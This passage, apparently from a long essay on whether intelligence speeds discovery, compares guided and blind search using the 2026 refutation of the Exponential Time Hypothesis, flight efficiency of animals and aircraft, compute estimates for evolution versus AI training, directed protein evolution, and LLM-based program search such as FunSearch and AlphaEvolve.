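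### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant *ε* > 0 such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in 2^(*εn*) steps. Hundreds of papers have relied on it to argue that other problems are hard.

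On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic published another. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean check of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than the one in the paper, but still low enough to refute the hypothesis. The exponent in the new running time is proportional to *n* log log *n*/√log *n* instead of *n*. The ratio of the new exponent to the old one approaches zero as *n* grows, which is sufficient to refute the hypothesis.

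Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network and simplifies it in rounds. The exponent shrinks extremely slowly as the number of nodes grows, because each round of the analysis squares the number of nodes but divides the exponent by only about √2. Halving the exponent takes two rounds, which would turn a network of 1,000 nodes into one of a trillion.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proven time limit beats the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the improved threshold is about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, it is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat earlier methods below about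 2^6000 variables, so better constants would not be enough to make the approach practical. Neither company presented its algorithm for practical use.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to every problem in which a machine can guess and check a solution in *t* steps. A computer can now solve any such problem in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than *t*. But there may be no saving when the running time is measured against another quantity, such as the number of points in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the chosen points have to form a connected network. The natural translation of such a problem with *n* points into 3-SAT uses about *n* log *n* variables, and the larger formula cancels the saving.

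Researchers disagreed at first about how much work the refutation had undone. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports an estimate by Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. But Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, found that many results survive almost unchanged if they rest on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. This Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out running times exponential in *n* to any fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99, and the new algorithms do not come close to violating it. For example, the refuted hypothesis implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes time exponential in about *n*^0.5, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out time exponential in *n*^0.49.

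The refutation is good evidence against treating a conjectured barrier as a limit on intelligence. Experts had failed to find such an algorithm for 27 years because nobody had thought of the right method. Not all of them had believed in the barrier, though. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says he felt vindicated because he had long doubted the hypothesis in public. He had also spent years trying to refute a stronger version of it, and his failed attempts led to faster algorithms for other problems.

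The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much weaker evidence that other barriers will fall, because the hypothesis claimed far more than P ≠ NP and so was easier to refute. P versus NP remains open. A practical polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would refute the commenter's argument to Kruel. A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that no searcher, however intelligent, could solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but we would still not know how often the problems that matter to scientists and engineers are among the hard cases.

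## Natural evolution compared with human engineering

The theorems apply only to problems simple enough to analyze. Flight is a real problem that both evolution and engineering have solved, and Kruel thought machines had never clearly surpassed birds and insects at it. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), and added a tenth machine in 2022. The project aimed to learn how artificial minds might eventually compare with biological ones.

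### Two measures of flight

The study measures the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy, and also that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, to account for the greater weight a heavy aircraft moves. The table gives seven of the twelve entries, with ranges from pessimistic to optimistic estimates.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
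| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model airplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 112 | 1,490 |

In 2020 the animals led on both measures. The albatross was 2 to 8 times ahead of the Boeing 747 on mass times distance. On distance alone, the monarch was at least 3,000 times ahead of the best machine, a model airplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. AI Impacts later added the Zephyr, an unmanned plane that stays up for weeks. It beat the albatross by a factor of about 50 on mass times distance and cut the monarch's lead on distance to about 200 times.

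The measures give different results because a heavier flyer needs more energy to stay up. On the same energy, a monarch butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as a 747, but the 747 is about 480 million times as heavy, so its mass multiplied by distance is about three times as great. Mass would matter to an airline but might not to a biologist tracking migration. Aircraft also lead on speed. A diving peregrine falcon reaches just under 400 kilometers per hour, about a ninth of the aircraft record. AI Impacts lists turning, hovering and landing among the many skills it did not score.

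### Free energy from the sun and wind

The Zephyr's score is misleadingly high because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the distance of a 26-day flight, 56,000 kilometers, by the energy in a single battery charge, 37.6 megajoules. The batteries recharged from the sun every day. If the plane used one full charge each night, its scores would fall to about 4.3 kg·m/J and 57 m/kJ, and counting the sunlight that powered the motors by day would lower them further. These corrected scores would put the Zephyr close to the albatross and raise the monarch's lead from 200 times to about 6,000.

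Basic physics supports this correction. A flyer's lift-to-drag ratio is how many meters it glides for each meter it sinks. In level flight, its score for mass times distance equals this ratio multiplied by the efficiency of its engine or muscles and divided by 9.8, the strength of gravity. A 747 has a ratio of about 17 and engines that are about 35 percent efficient, which gives 0.61, the middle of AI Impacts' range. Even with a perfect motor, a plane would need a ratio of about 1,100 to score 112, and the best gliders reach about 70.

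The albatross also uses outside energy. With a ratio of about 20 and muscles that are about 25 percent efficient, it would score only 0.5 on its own power, slightly less than the 747. It gets the rest of its score from the wind, by climbing and diving between slow air near the waves and faster air above. AI Impacts did not count sun or wind energy as energy used by any flyer, so the comparison between the albatross and the Zephyr depends largely on which collects more of it.

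The monarch's lead on distance looks safer, although AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes its figures as "very rough". They rest on a few papers, and the low estimate assumes that the butterfly soars half the time. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*, a monarch uses 24 to 31 times as much energy flapping as gliding. But in the formula AI Impacts used, a monarch that flapped all the way would still cover 99 meters per joule instead of 108. The formula assumes a flapping speed of 50 kilometers per hour, which is fast for a butterfly, but at a third of that speed, the monarch's distance per joule would still be about 30 times even the Zephyr's inflated score.

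Energy storage is one of several reasons small machines do badly. In University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*, a researcher points out that monarchs can migrate 3,000 kilometers, farther than state-of-the-art drones can fly. Fat holds about 38 megajoules per kilogram and the Zephyr's batteries hold 1.6, so a drone with wings as good as a monarch's would still run out of energy much sooner. At the other end of the size range, evolution has produced no flying animal comparable to a 300-tonne airliner.

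In 2020 AI Impacts noticed that all the scores for mass times distance were within a factor of 100, while the scores for distance alone ranged over more than eight orders of magnitude. It took the narrow range as some evidence that a more determined effort would not easily do much better. The Zephyr seemed to refute this, but its corrected score is only slightly above the albatross's. Evolution and human engineering search so differently that a physical limit probably explains why their results are so close. Lift-to-drag ratios are hard to raise, and no motor is more than 100 percent efficient. Such limits would hold back any designer, so we can learn little from them about whether intelligence itself has a ceiling.

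AI Impacts calls the study weak evidence about what evolution or human engineering could achieve. The sample is small, and none of these flyers was built or evolved to maximize only these two measures; an albatross, for example, also has to feed itself and raise chicks.

### How long the designs took to find

The scores rate finished designs, but Kruel also asked what it takes to find them. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the 747-400, which scores about 15 times as high as the Wright Flyer, entered service in 1989. Engineers therefore took 86 years to reach a design roughly as good as an albatross flying on its own muscles, which makes them about 1.7 million times faster than evolution.

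This comparison overstates the engineers' speed, because they started with metallurgy, calculus and gasoline engines, and could watch birds. Even if we count from the invention of writing, about 5,000 years ago, they were still 30,000 times faster. But evolution also had to produce an animal that grows from an egg and repairs its own wings, which no aircraft does.

The gap is wider if we count trials. Perhaps 50 billion birds are alive today. If there had always been that many, with a new generation every two years, about 4 × 10¹⁸ birds would have lived. People have built a few million aircraft, from far fewer designs. The ratio is only a rough guide because most of those birds tested nothing new about flight. Nobody has worked out how much energy either search used. Protein design experiments allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of search can start from the same molecule.

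The best flying animals and machines perform similarly once mass is taken into account, although the animals are far better at small sizes. But engineering found its designs at least tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did.

### The computation that went into intelligence

Researchers have estimated how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, studied how much computation it might take to develop an AI that could transform the world. As a cautious upper estimate, Cotra used the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals, from the first creatures with neurons to modern humans, and calculated it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

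Most of this total comes from tiny animals. About 10²¹ nematode worms and similar creatures are alive at any moment. If each of their nervous systems performs 10,000 FLOP per second, together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. To the nearest power of ten, 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started with the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and estimated how much computation it could have powered. An earlier version of this method, by Ege Erdil, assumed that nature computes as efficiently as physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then the efficiency of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They considered both bounds conservative because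 most organisms probably process information less efficiently than people do.

If the lower bound is right, Cotra's estimate is at least five times too high. But the bound is uncertain because it depends heavily on how much of the sunlight fed nervous systems. A common estimate is that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts. At that rate, all the sunlight since the first neurons could have powered about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so bounds near 10⁴⁰ can hold only if less than a millionth of that energy reached nervous systems. That is plausible, since most sunlight never reaches a plant, let alone an animal's brain.

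On the engineering side, the research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably used more. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for 100 days, that run took about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

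| Estimate for evolution | Divided by Grok 4 | Divided by Nesov's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (Cotra) | 200 trillion | 77 trillion |
| 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 40 trillion | 15 trillion |

At face value, evolution used tens of trillions of times as much computation to produce people as engineers used to produce a capable AI model. This comparison has several flaws, some of which overstate the difference while others understate it.

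### What the division leaves out

A final training run is only the last step of the engineers' search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that figures for training computation exclude the computation used for experiments, and puts OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025. Earlier record runs add little, because training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so all the previous years' records together come to only a quarter of the latest. The experiments may add much more. But even if everything outside the final run used a thousand times as much computation as the run, Cotra's estimate would still be 200 billion times higher than the total.

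A more serious problem is that the engineers could learn from what evolution had already produced. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and language models learn from text that people wrote. One way to correct for this is to add human thought to the engineers' total computation. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each brain ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, all human thinking comes to about 10³⁵ FLOP. Adding all of it is far too much, since most of this thinking had nothing to do with AI or with the texts it trains on. Even so, evolution used a million times more computation.

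But those human brains were a product of evolution. If engineers could never have built an intelligent machine without evolved minds to learn from, all the resources evolution used should be counted in the engineers' total too, and their advantage disappears. How much of those resources to count depends on what we want to know. If we want to predict what engineers can do next, we can leave them out, because the evolved example already exists. Kruel's question is whether directed search is better at finding something genuinely new, and the AI model is a poor test of that because it is partly a copy.

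The estimate for evolution also leaves out the environment. It counts the computation in animals' brains but not the effects of the soil, weather and predators that tested them. Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's method, and Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify the omission, with little success. Its size depends on how detailed an environment evolution needed. Another 10²⁵ FLOP per second, spread over the Earth's surface, would give each ten-by-ten-meter square about as much computation as a good graphics card and would only double the total. If every worm needed its own detailed world, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would rise about ten-million-fold. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to rerun evolution on a computer. In the comparison with engineers, counting the environment can only widen the gap, unless we also count the physical world on the engineers' side.

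Another complication, which a commenter raised with Kruel, is that evolution selects for reproduction, not intelligence. For most nematodes, a bigger brain would have wasted food. The total for all animal computation therefore includes much that did not go toward producing intelligence. A search that bred animals for intelligence might have needed a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP, even if all the variation was random. So an unknown part of the ratio reflects the difference in goals, and only the rest reflects the benefit of foresight.

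In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a reason that estimates based on evolution could be too low. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet. If it evolved on only one in a billion planets with animals, the average computation per success would be 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a billion times Cotra's figure. The inhabitants of the planet where it evolved would still see what we see.

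The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet both lines evolved sophisticated learning. Our existence did not depend on octopuses becoming clever, so the fact that they did is fair evidence that evolving sophisticated learning from a simple nervous system is not wildly improbable. It is not evidence about the steps before that ancestor, such as the origin of complex cells, or about the last step to science, which only one species has taken.

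Finally, the evolved human brain needs very little computation to learn. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person has used about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30, roughly 500 times less than Grok 4's training run. As with flight, evolution needed an enormous search, but some of the designs it produced are still more efficient than the engineers' versions.

### Moravec's estimate and the growth of human brains

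The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared, while the computing power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. By these estimates, machines progressed about ten million times faster. This ratio is similar to the one for flight, but it compares the growth of hardware, and part of that growth came from increased industry spending. Doubling the size of a brain or chip does not necessarily double its intelligence, let alone the number of discoveries it makes.

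Moravec's average also hides a late acceleration in brain growth. *Australopithecus*, an ape that walked upright about four million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimeters. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had about 900, and *Homo sapiens*, which appeared about 300,000 years ago, has about 1,350. Brain size therefore doubled roughly every two and a half million years, six times faster than Moravec's average.

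Yudkowsky treats the timing of human evolution as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. If each improvement in thinking had been exponentially harder for evolution to find than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the previous step. It took 1.6 million years, while the previous step took a little over two million. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is heavily oversimplified.

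The computation also looks small. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain as powerful as a modern one, those brains would have performed about 10³⁴ FLOP over four million years, a ten-millionth of Cotra's total. Evolving a human brain from an ape's therefore took very little further search.

This is good evidence that brains could still be improved easily at that stage, but weaker evidence about returns to intelligence in discovery, because the fossils only record skull sizes. People had brains of modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they had science, and much of what separates us from apes may come from accumulated culture. The brain growth may also have been fast because selection was unusually strong, rather than because improvements were easy. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe applies here too, since any species that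 can ask the question must come from a line whose brains grew a lot.

A natural reply to Yudkowsky is that human brains have not become noticeably larger in the last 300,000 years, and some researchers think they have shrunk. If more intelligence had kept helping, selection should have kept increasing it, so perhaps further increases stopped being beneficial.

Selection, however responds to a trait's benefits minus its drawbacks, and a large brain has serious drawbacks. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest, and in a young child the share is far higher. Another 100 cubic centimeters of brain would need about 30 more kilocalories a day, which is a few bites of bread now but could have decided who survived a famine. Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. Human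 babies are already born with brains less than a third of their adult size, which leaves them helpless for years. Brains would stop evolving to be larger once the drawbacks of further growth matched the benefits, even if each extra bit of intelligence was still as useful as the last.

Natural selection also favors discovery less than its total benefits would justify. Someone who invents a better fishhook benefits, but so does every neighbor who copies it, including those who compete with the inventor's children. The invention therefore helps the group much more than it helps spread the inventor's genes. Selection could have stopped favoring larger brains even though a more capable mind would still have discovered much more.

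## Experiments that compare guided search with random variation

Birds and aircraft differ in many ways besides how evolution and engineers found their designs. In a laboratory, researchers can compare guided search with random variation more directly by starting both from the same molecule, giving them the same goal and counting the trials. They have also run similar comparisons on computer programs, which are much quicker to test than molecules.

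### How rare working proteins are

A protein is a chain of amino acids. These come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 80 has 20⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁴. For *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 trillion such chains at random and kept those that stuck to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. This left four new proteins. In ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, Szostak estimates that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins works. That rate is higher than four in 6 trillion, presumably because the procedure lost many proteins that worked.

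Binding ATP is a fairly easy task for a protein. *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning*, a review, gives a range of one in 10¹¹ to one in 10⁷⁷ for the fraction of protein sequences that are functional. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so if one in 10⁷⁷ is right for some function, nobody could find a protein that performs it by making random chains.

Biologists usually start directed evolution with a protein that already does a little of what they want. They make mutated copies of it, measure how well each one works, and use the best as the parent of the next round. This is evolutionary discovery with a person choosing the goal. It works because a working protein usually has other working proteins one mutation away. But it has trouble when the path to a better protein passes through worse ones, for example when two mutations each do harm alone but help a great deal together.

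### Letting a model choose the mutations

Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, chose a problem of this kind. They wanted a microbial enzyme to carry out a reaction it does not perform in nature, and to make mostly one of two possible forms of the product. They allowed changes at five positions, which gives 3.2 million variants. No single change helped much, and combining the most promising ones failed too.

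They then tested 216 variants with random amino acids at all five positions and trained a model on the results. The model chose 90 variants to test next, and nearly a third of these were better than the best of the 216 random ones. After retraining on those results, the model chose another 90. The yield of the desired product rose from 12 percent to 93 percent.

If 217 variants come from the same random library, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one has a 1 in 217 chance of beating the other 216. At that rate, another 90 random variants would have produced 0.4 improvements on average. The model's 90 variants produced almost 30, about 70 times as many.

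The advantage of guided search is smaller if we count the 216 variants that trained the model. The guided search tested 306 variants in all. A random search would have to test about 6,700, or about 22 times as many, to expect 30 that beat the best of the first 216. The advantage would be much smaller for someone who needed only one improvement, because testing another 216 random variants would have had an even chance of finding one.

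These figures rely on a calculated control, but another experiment tested its control directly. *Using structured libraries, selection, and machine learning* compared two collections of variants of Aurora, a piece of DNA that speeds up a reaction with a fluorescent product. One collection had random mutations. The other was guided by a rule that biologists already understood, and contained only sequences that should fold into the right overall shape. The guided collection held about 40 times as many different working sequences.

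It is less clear whether the guided search also needs fewer trials than directed evolution. Yang and colleagues estimate that changing one position at a time would have taken about five rounds and more laboratory work, but they did not run that search on the enzyme. They simulated both searches on two other proteins, using measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations at four positions. The guided search generally found better variants than the average one-at-a-time search. However, it measured 480 variants per attempt, while the one-at-a-time search needs only 76, for the 19 alternatives at each of four positions. The simulations therefore show that guided search is better at avoiding dead ends, but not that it uses fewer trials.

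Chance also played a part in the enzyme experiment. Several of the 216 random variants made far more of the desired product than any variant tested before. Changing five positions at once was therefore enough to cross the fitness gap, and the model contributed by learning from the variants that had crossed it. The model's choices also included a random element, so that some variants with uncertain predictions would be tested.

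*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* gives limited support to Kruel's suggestion that noise can help discovery. It argues that testing only the variants with the highest predicted scores produces data too uniform to train a good model for the next round. But in its simulations on 20 proteins, a method for making each batch more varied had little effect. FolDE, the paper's method, found 23 percent more of the top tenth of variants than the best alternative, mainly because it used a protein language model.

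### Learning from evolution's results

A protein language model learns from natural protein sequences which amino acids tend to occur together. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro*, combined such a model with repeated rounds of testing. According to the review *Foundation models in bioinformatics*, EVOLVEpro needed little experimental data and improved the desired properties of six proteins by up to a hundredfold. The hundredfold gain is the largest rather than the typical one, and because it is measured against the starting protein, it doesn't show what the same number of random variants would have achieved.

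Much of this success may come from evolution. *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models* (Hie, Shanker and colleagues, 2023) used models that had no information about what the antibodies were supposed to bind. The models suggested only mutations that looked plausible in a natural protein, and this was enough to improve the antibodies. Most random mutations damage a protein, so a model that avoids the damaging ones saves many trials even without information about the goal. The patterns that make this possible come from natural selection, which eliminated failed variants over billions of years.

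The enzyme experiment is better evidence for goal-directed search. Yang and colleagues found that predictions based on natural sequences correlated only weakly with success, probably because natural enzymes did not evolve to catalyze this reaction. Their model learned almost everything from measurements made during the experiment, although the original enzyme came from evolution and the team used earlier studies to choose which five positions to change.

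A model's guidance may also fail far from its training data. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* describes a model used to design new versions of the enzyme DHFR. Designs close to the training data worked, but those further away did not. This bears on Kruel's doubt about finding anything genuinely new, because a model has the least evidence about the most novel designs.

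### Designing proteins from scratch

Some programs design a protein without starting from a natural one. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) presented RFdiffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a protein structure. BindCraft uses AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. It calculates how to change a sequence so that AlphaFold2 predicts a better fit with a chosen target, and repeats this many times. This lets it follow a gradient without testing each change in the laboratory.

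*One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports that between 10 and 100 percent of BindCraft's designs bound to their targets, depending on the target. A 2026 Princeton University lecture of the same title gives the average as 46 percent. Earlier programs, which relied on approximate physics, generally succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, and less than 0.01 percent for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. A laboratory needs to test about two designs for each success at a rate of 46 percent, 100 at 1 percent, and 10,000 at 0.01 percent.

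This comparison is weaker than the one with Aurora because the programs did not all face the same targets. Success rates also vary widely between tests. Anthropic used a pooled set of 3,532 designs for 13 targets, and 391 of the designs (11 percent) worked. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports that, on shorter chains, BindCraft produced good binders for a cancer protein called MDM2 but none for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that many cancer drugs target.

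Another program, *BoltzGen*, was tested on nine targets unlike any protein that has a known binding partner in the public archive, which made memorization less likely. Tests of at most 15 designs per target found strong binders for six of the nine. BoltzGen had still learned from natural proteins, but it could not have just copied a known binder for a similar target.

The small number of laboratory tests follows a much larger search by computer. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* describes a search for proteins that bind to a molecule found on certain cancer cells. The researchers generated 20,000 to 30,000 structures with RFdiffusion and 1,000 to 2,000 acceptable designs with BindCraft before choosing any to test. If each of these counts as a trial, the total is in the same range as a large laboratory screen. Fewer laboratory tests are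 needed mainly because the model is accurate enough to reject most bad designs beforehand.

### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied a similar idea to computer programs. Their system, FunSearch, gives a language model two earlier programs and prompts it to write a better one. FunSearch then runs the new program, scores the result and stores the program if it works. Programs with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts. The system also keeps several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the worst populations with copies of programs from the better ones.

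This is still variation and selection, but the variation comes from a model trained on a great deal of code. To find out how much the model mattered, the FunSearch team replaced or removed parts of the system and had each version search for a collection of 3,003 strings of digits that satisfies strict rules. Mathematicians use such collections to build large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line.

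| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full collection |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per request | 1 of 5 |
| One population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No human-written outline for the program | 0 of 5 |
| Weaker language model (StarCoder) | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank similar versions. A version with a true success rate of 40 percent would still fail all five about 8 percent of the time. The result for random changes is much more convincing. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that this version generated more than 50 million programs, compared with about 2 million for a successful search with the language model, and that every run stopped improving at least 240 strings short of the target.

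The team also gave random search an advantage by adjusting the possible changes so that it could rebuild some of FunSearch's best programs. Random changes still got further than the team expected, with the help of selection and the human-written outline, which left only a small part of the program to find.

Human insight also made the search easier. The team noticed that a smaller collection found by FunSearch was symmetrical, so they limited the search for the larger one to symmetrical collections. A conventional solver, which rules out possibilities by logic, did not find the larger collection even when the team gave it constraints hand-written by experts and ran 1,024 copies for at least 50 hours each.

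Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch built around stronger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of a program, compared with only 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and it gives the model background information and detailed results. It needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. We cannot attribute this thousandfold reduction to the stronger models alone, because so much else changed. Each attempt can also take far more computation, since scoring one program may take 100 hours of computing.

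Larger models also improved AlphaEvolve's results but not FunSearch's. FunSearch may have given its model too little information and let it change too few lines of code for extra ability to matter. If so, returns to intelligence rose because DeepMind removed these limits in AlphaEvolve.

Novikov and colleagues tested this more directly on the problem of multiplying matrices with as few multiplications as possible. With the same computing budget, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model. It also did worse when they removed the background information or the evolutionary loop.

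More trials can sometimes, but not always, make up for a weaker model. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a small open model failed within the usual budget to match AlphaEvolve's result for packing circles into a square, but beat it after 50 more rounds. By contrast, FunSearch's random changes stopped producing improvements long before they reached the goal.

### Simple methods do almost as well

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the elaborate evolutionary part of these systems was necessary. They could not run AlphaEvolve itself, so they compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. One method sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best. The other sampled a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that had run without errors, and then sampled another batch. Each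 method had a budget of $20 per problem.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

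Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and successive batches did so on six. Both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten hard planning problems that required good approximate solutions. Small differences on the mathematical problems mean little because ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each. AlphaEvolve's figures probably reflect a larger budget and more expert advice.

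The independent requests that Gideoni and colleagues call "random sampling" are not random variation in Kruel's sense, because every program comes from a model trained on a huge amount of human mathematics and code. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can work without much of the machinery of evolution, but it gives no evidence that evolutionary search would work without such a model.

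These results seem to conflict with the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve experiments, in which removing evolution made results worse. This may be because Gideoni and colleagues used newer models, which can reach a good answer in fewer steps. The value of evolution may also depend on the problem. Building gradually on earlier attempts seems to help on the sphere problem, where all three $20 searches fell far short of AlphaEvolve.

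Different search systems can plateau at the same result even when a better one is possible. This happened with the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how concentrated a function and its frequencies can both be. Four systems all reached 0.3521, a tiny improvement on the previous record of 0.3523. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482 with the same budget. This human reformulation improved the record about 20 times as much as the search had.

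Advice in the request can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement for packing circles in all three runs when the request included expert hints, but in only one of three when it contained just a minimal description.

Knowledge from published research can have a similar effect. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), an evolutionary system raised the score of a program that predicts molecular properties from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system could also search the scientific literature, the score rose to 0.815, a gain four times as large. Since the additional improvement came from more information, we should not count it as a return to intelligence.

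### Costs that the trial counts leave out

Counts of trials usually leave out the work of training the model. FunSearch's developers estimate that one search for the collection of 3,003 strings costs $800 to $1,400 with StarCoder and uses 0.5 percent of the energy needed to train that model. Training therefore used about as much energy as 200 searches. If the model were used for only one search, training would account for almost all the energy used, but spread over 10,000 searches it would add only 2 percent to the energy used by each.

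Failed runs also add to the cost. FunSearch found its record cap set, 512 points in eight dimensions, in 4 of 140 runs. If each run cost about as much as the searches for digit strings, each success cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000.

The variant counts reported for protein experiments can leave out earlier measurements in the same way. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* reports a method that needs only 100 to 200 variants in a single round, instead of the usual five to ten rounds. But for one of the proteins, the researchers began with measurements of more than 11,000 variants, which is partly why the later round was efficient.

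All these systems also had goals that were easy to score. AlphaEvolve needs a program that can grade every attempt, so Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require experiments by hand. The protein experiments were slower, but each measured something definite, such as yield or binding strength. A physicist looking for a new theory often has no such score. Blind search would have the same problem, because selection also requires a way to tell better from worse.

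Deciding what to score can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The number of programs tested does not include this work, although it was much of the goal-directed search.

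## How much of human discovery came from trial, error and luck

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel also asked how much of what we know came from dumb luck and how much from deliberate problem solving. The answer depends on what counts as luck. A toolmaker may try changes and keep the ones that work without knowing why they do. A chemist may find one thing while looking for another. A scientist may also be lucky to come along just after someone else has found the missing piece, which is how Kruel explained Einstein's success.

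### Improving a wheel without understanding it

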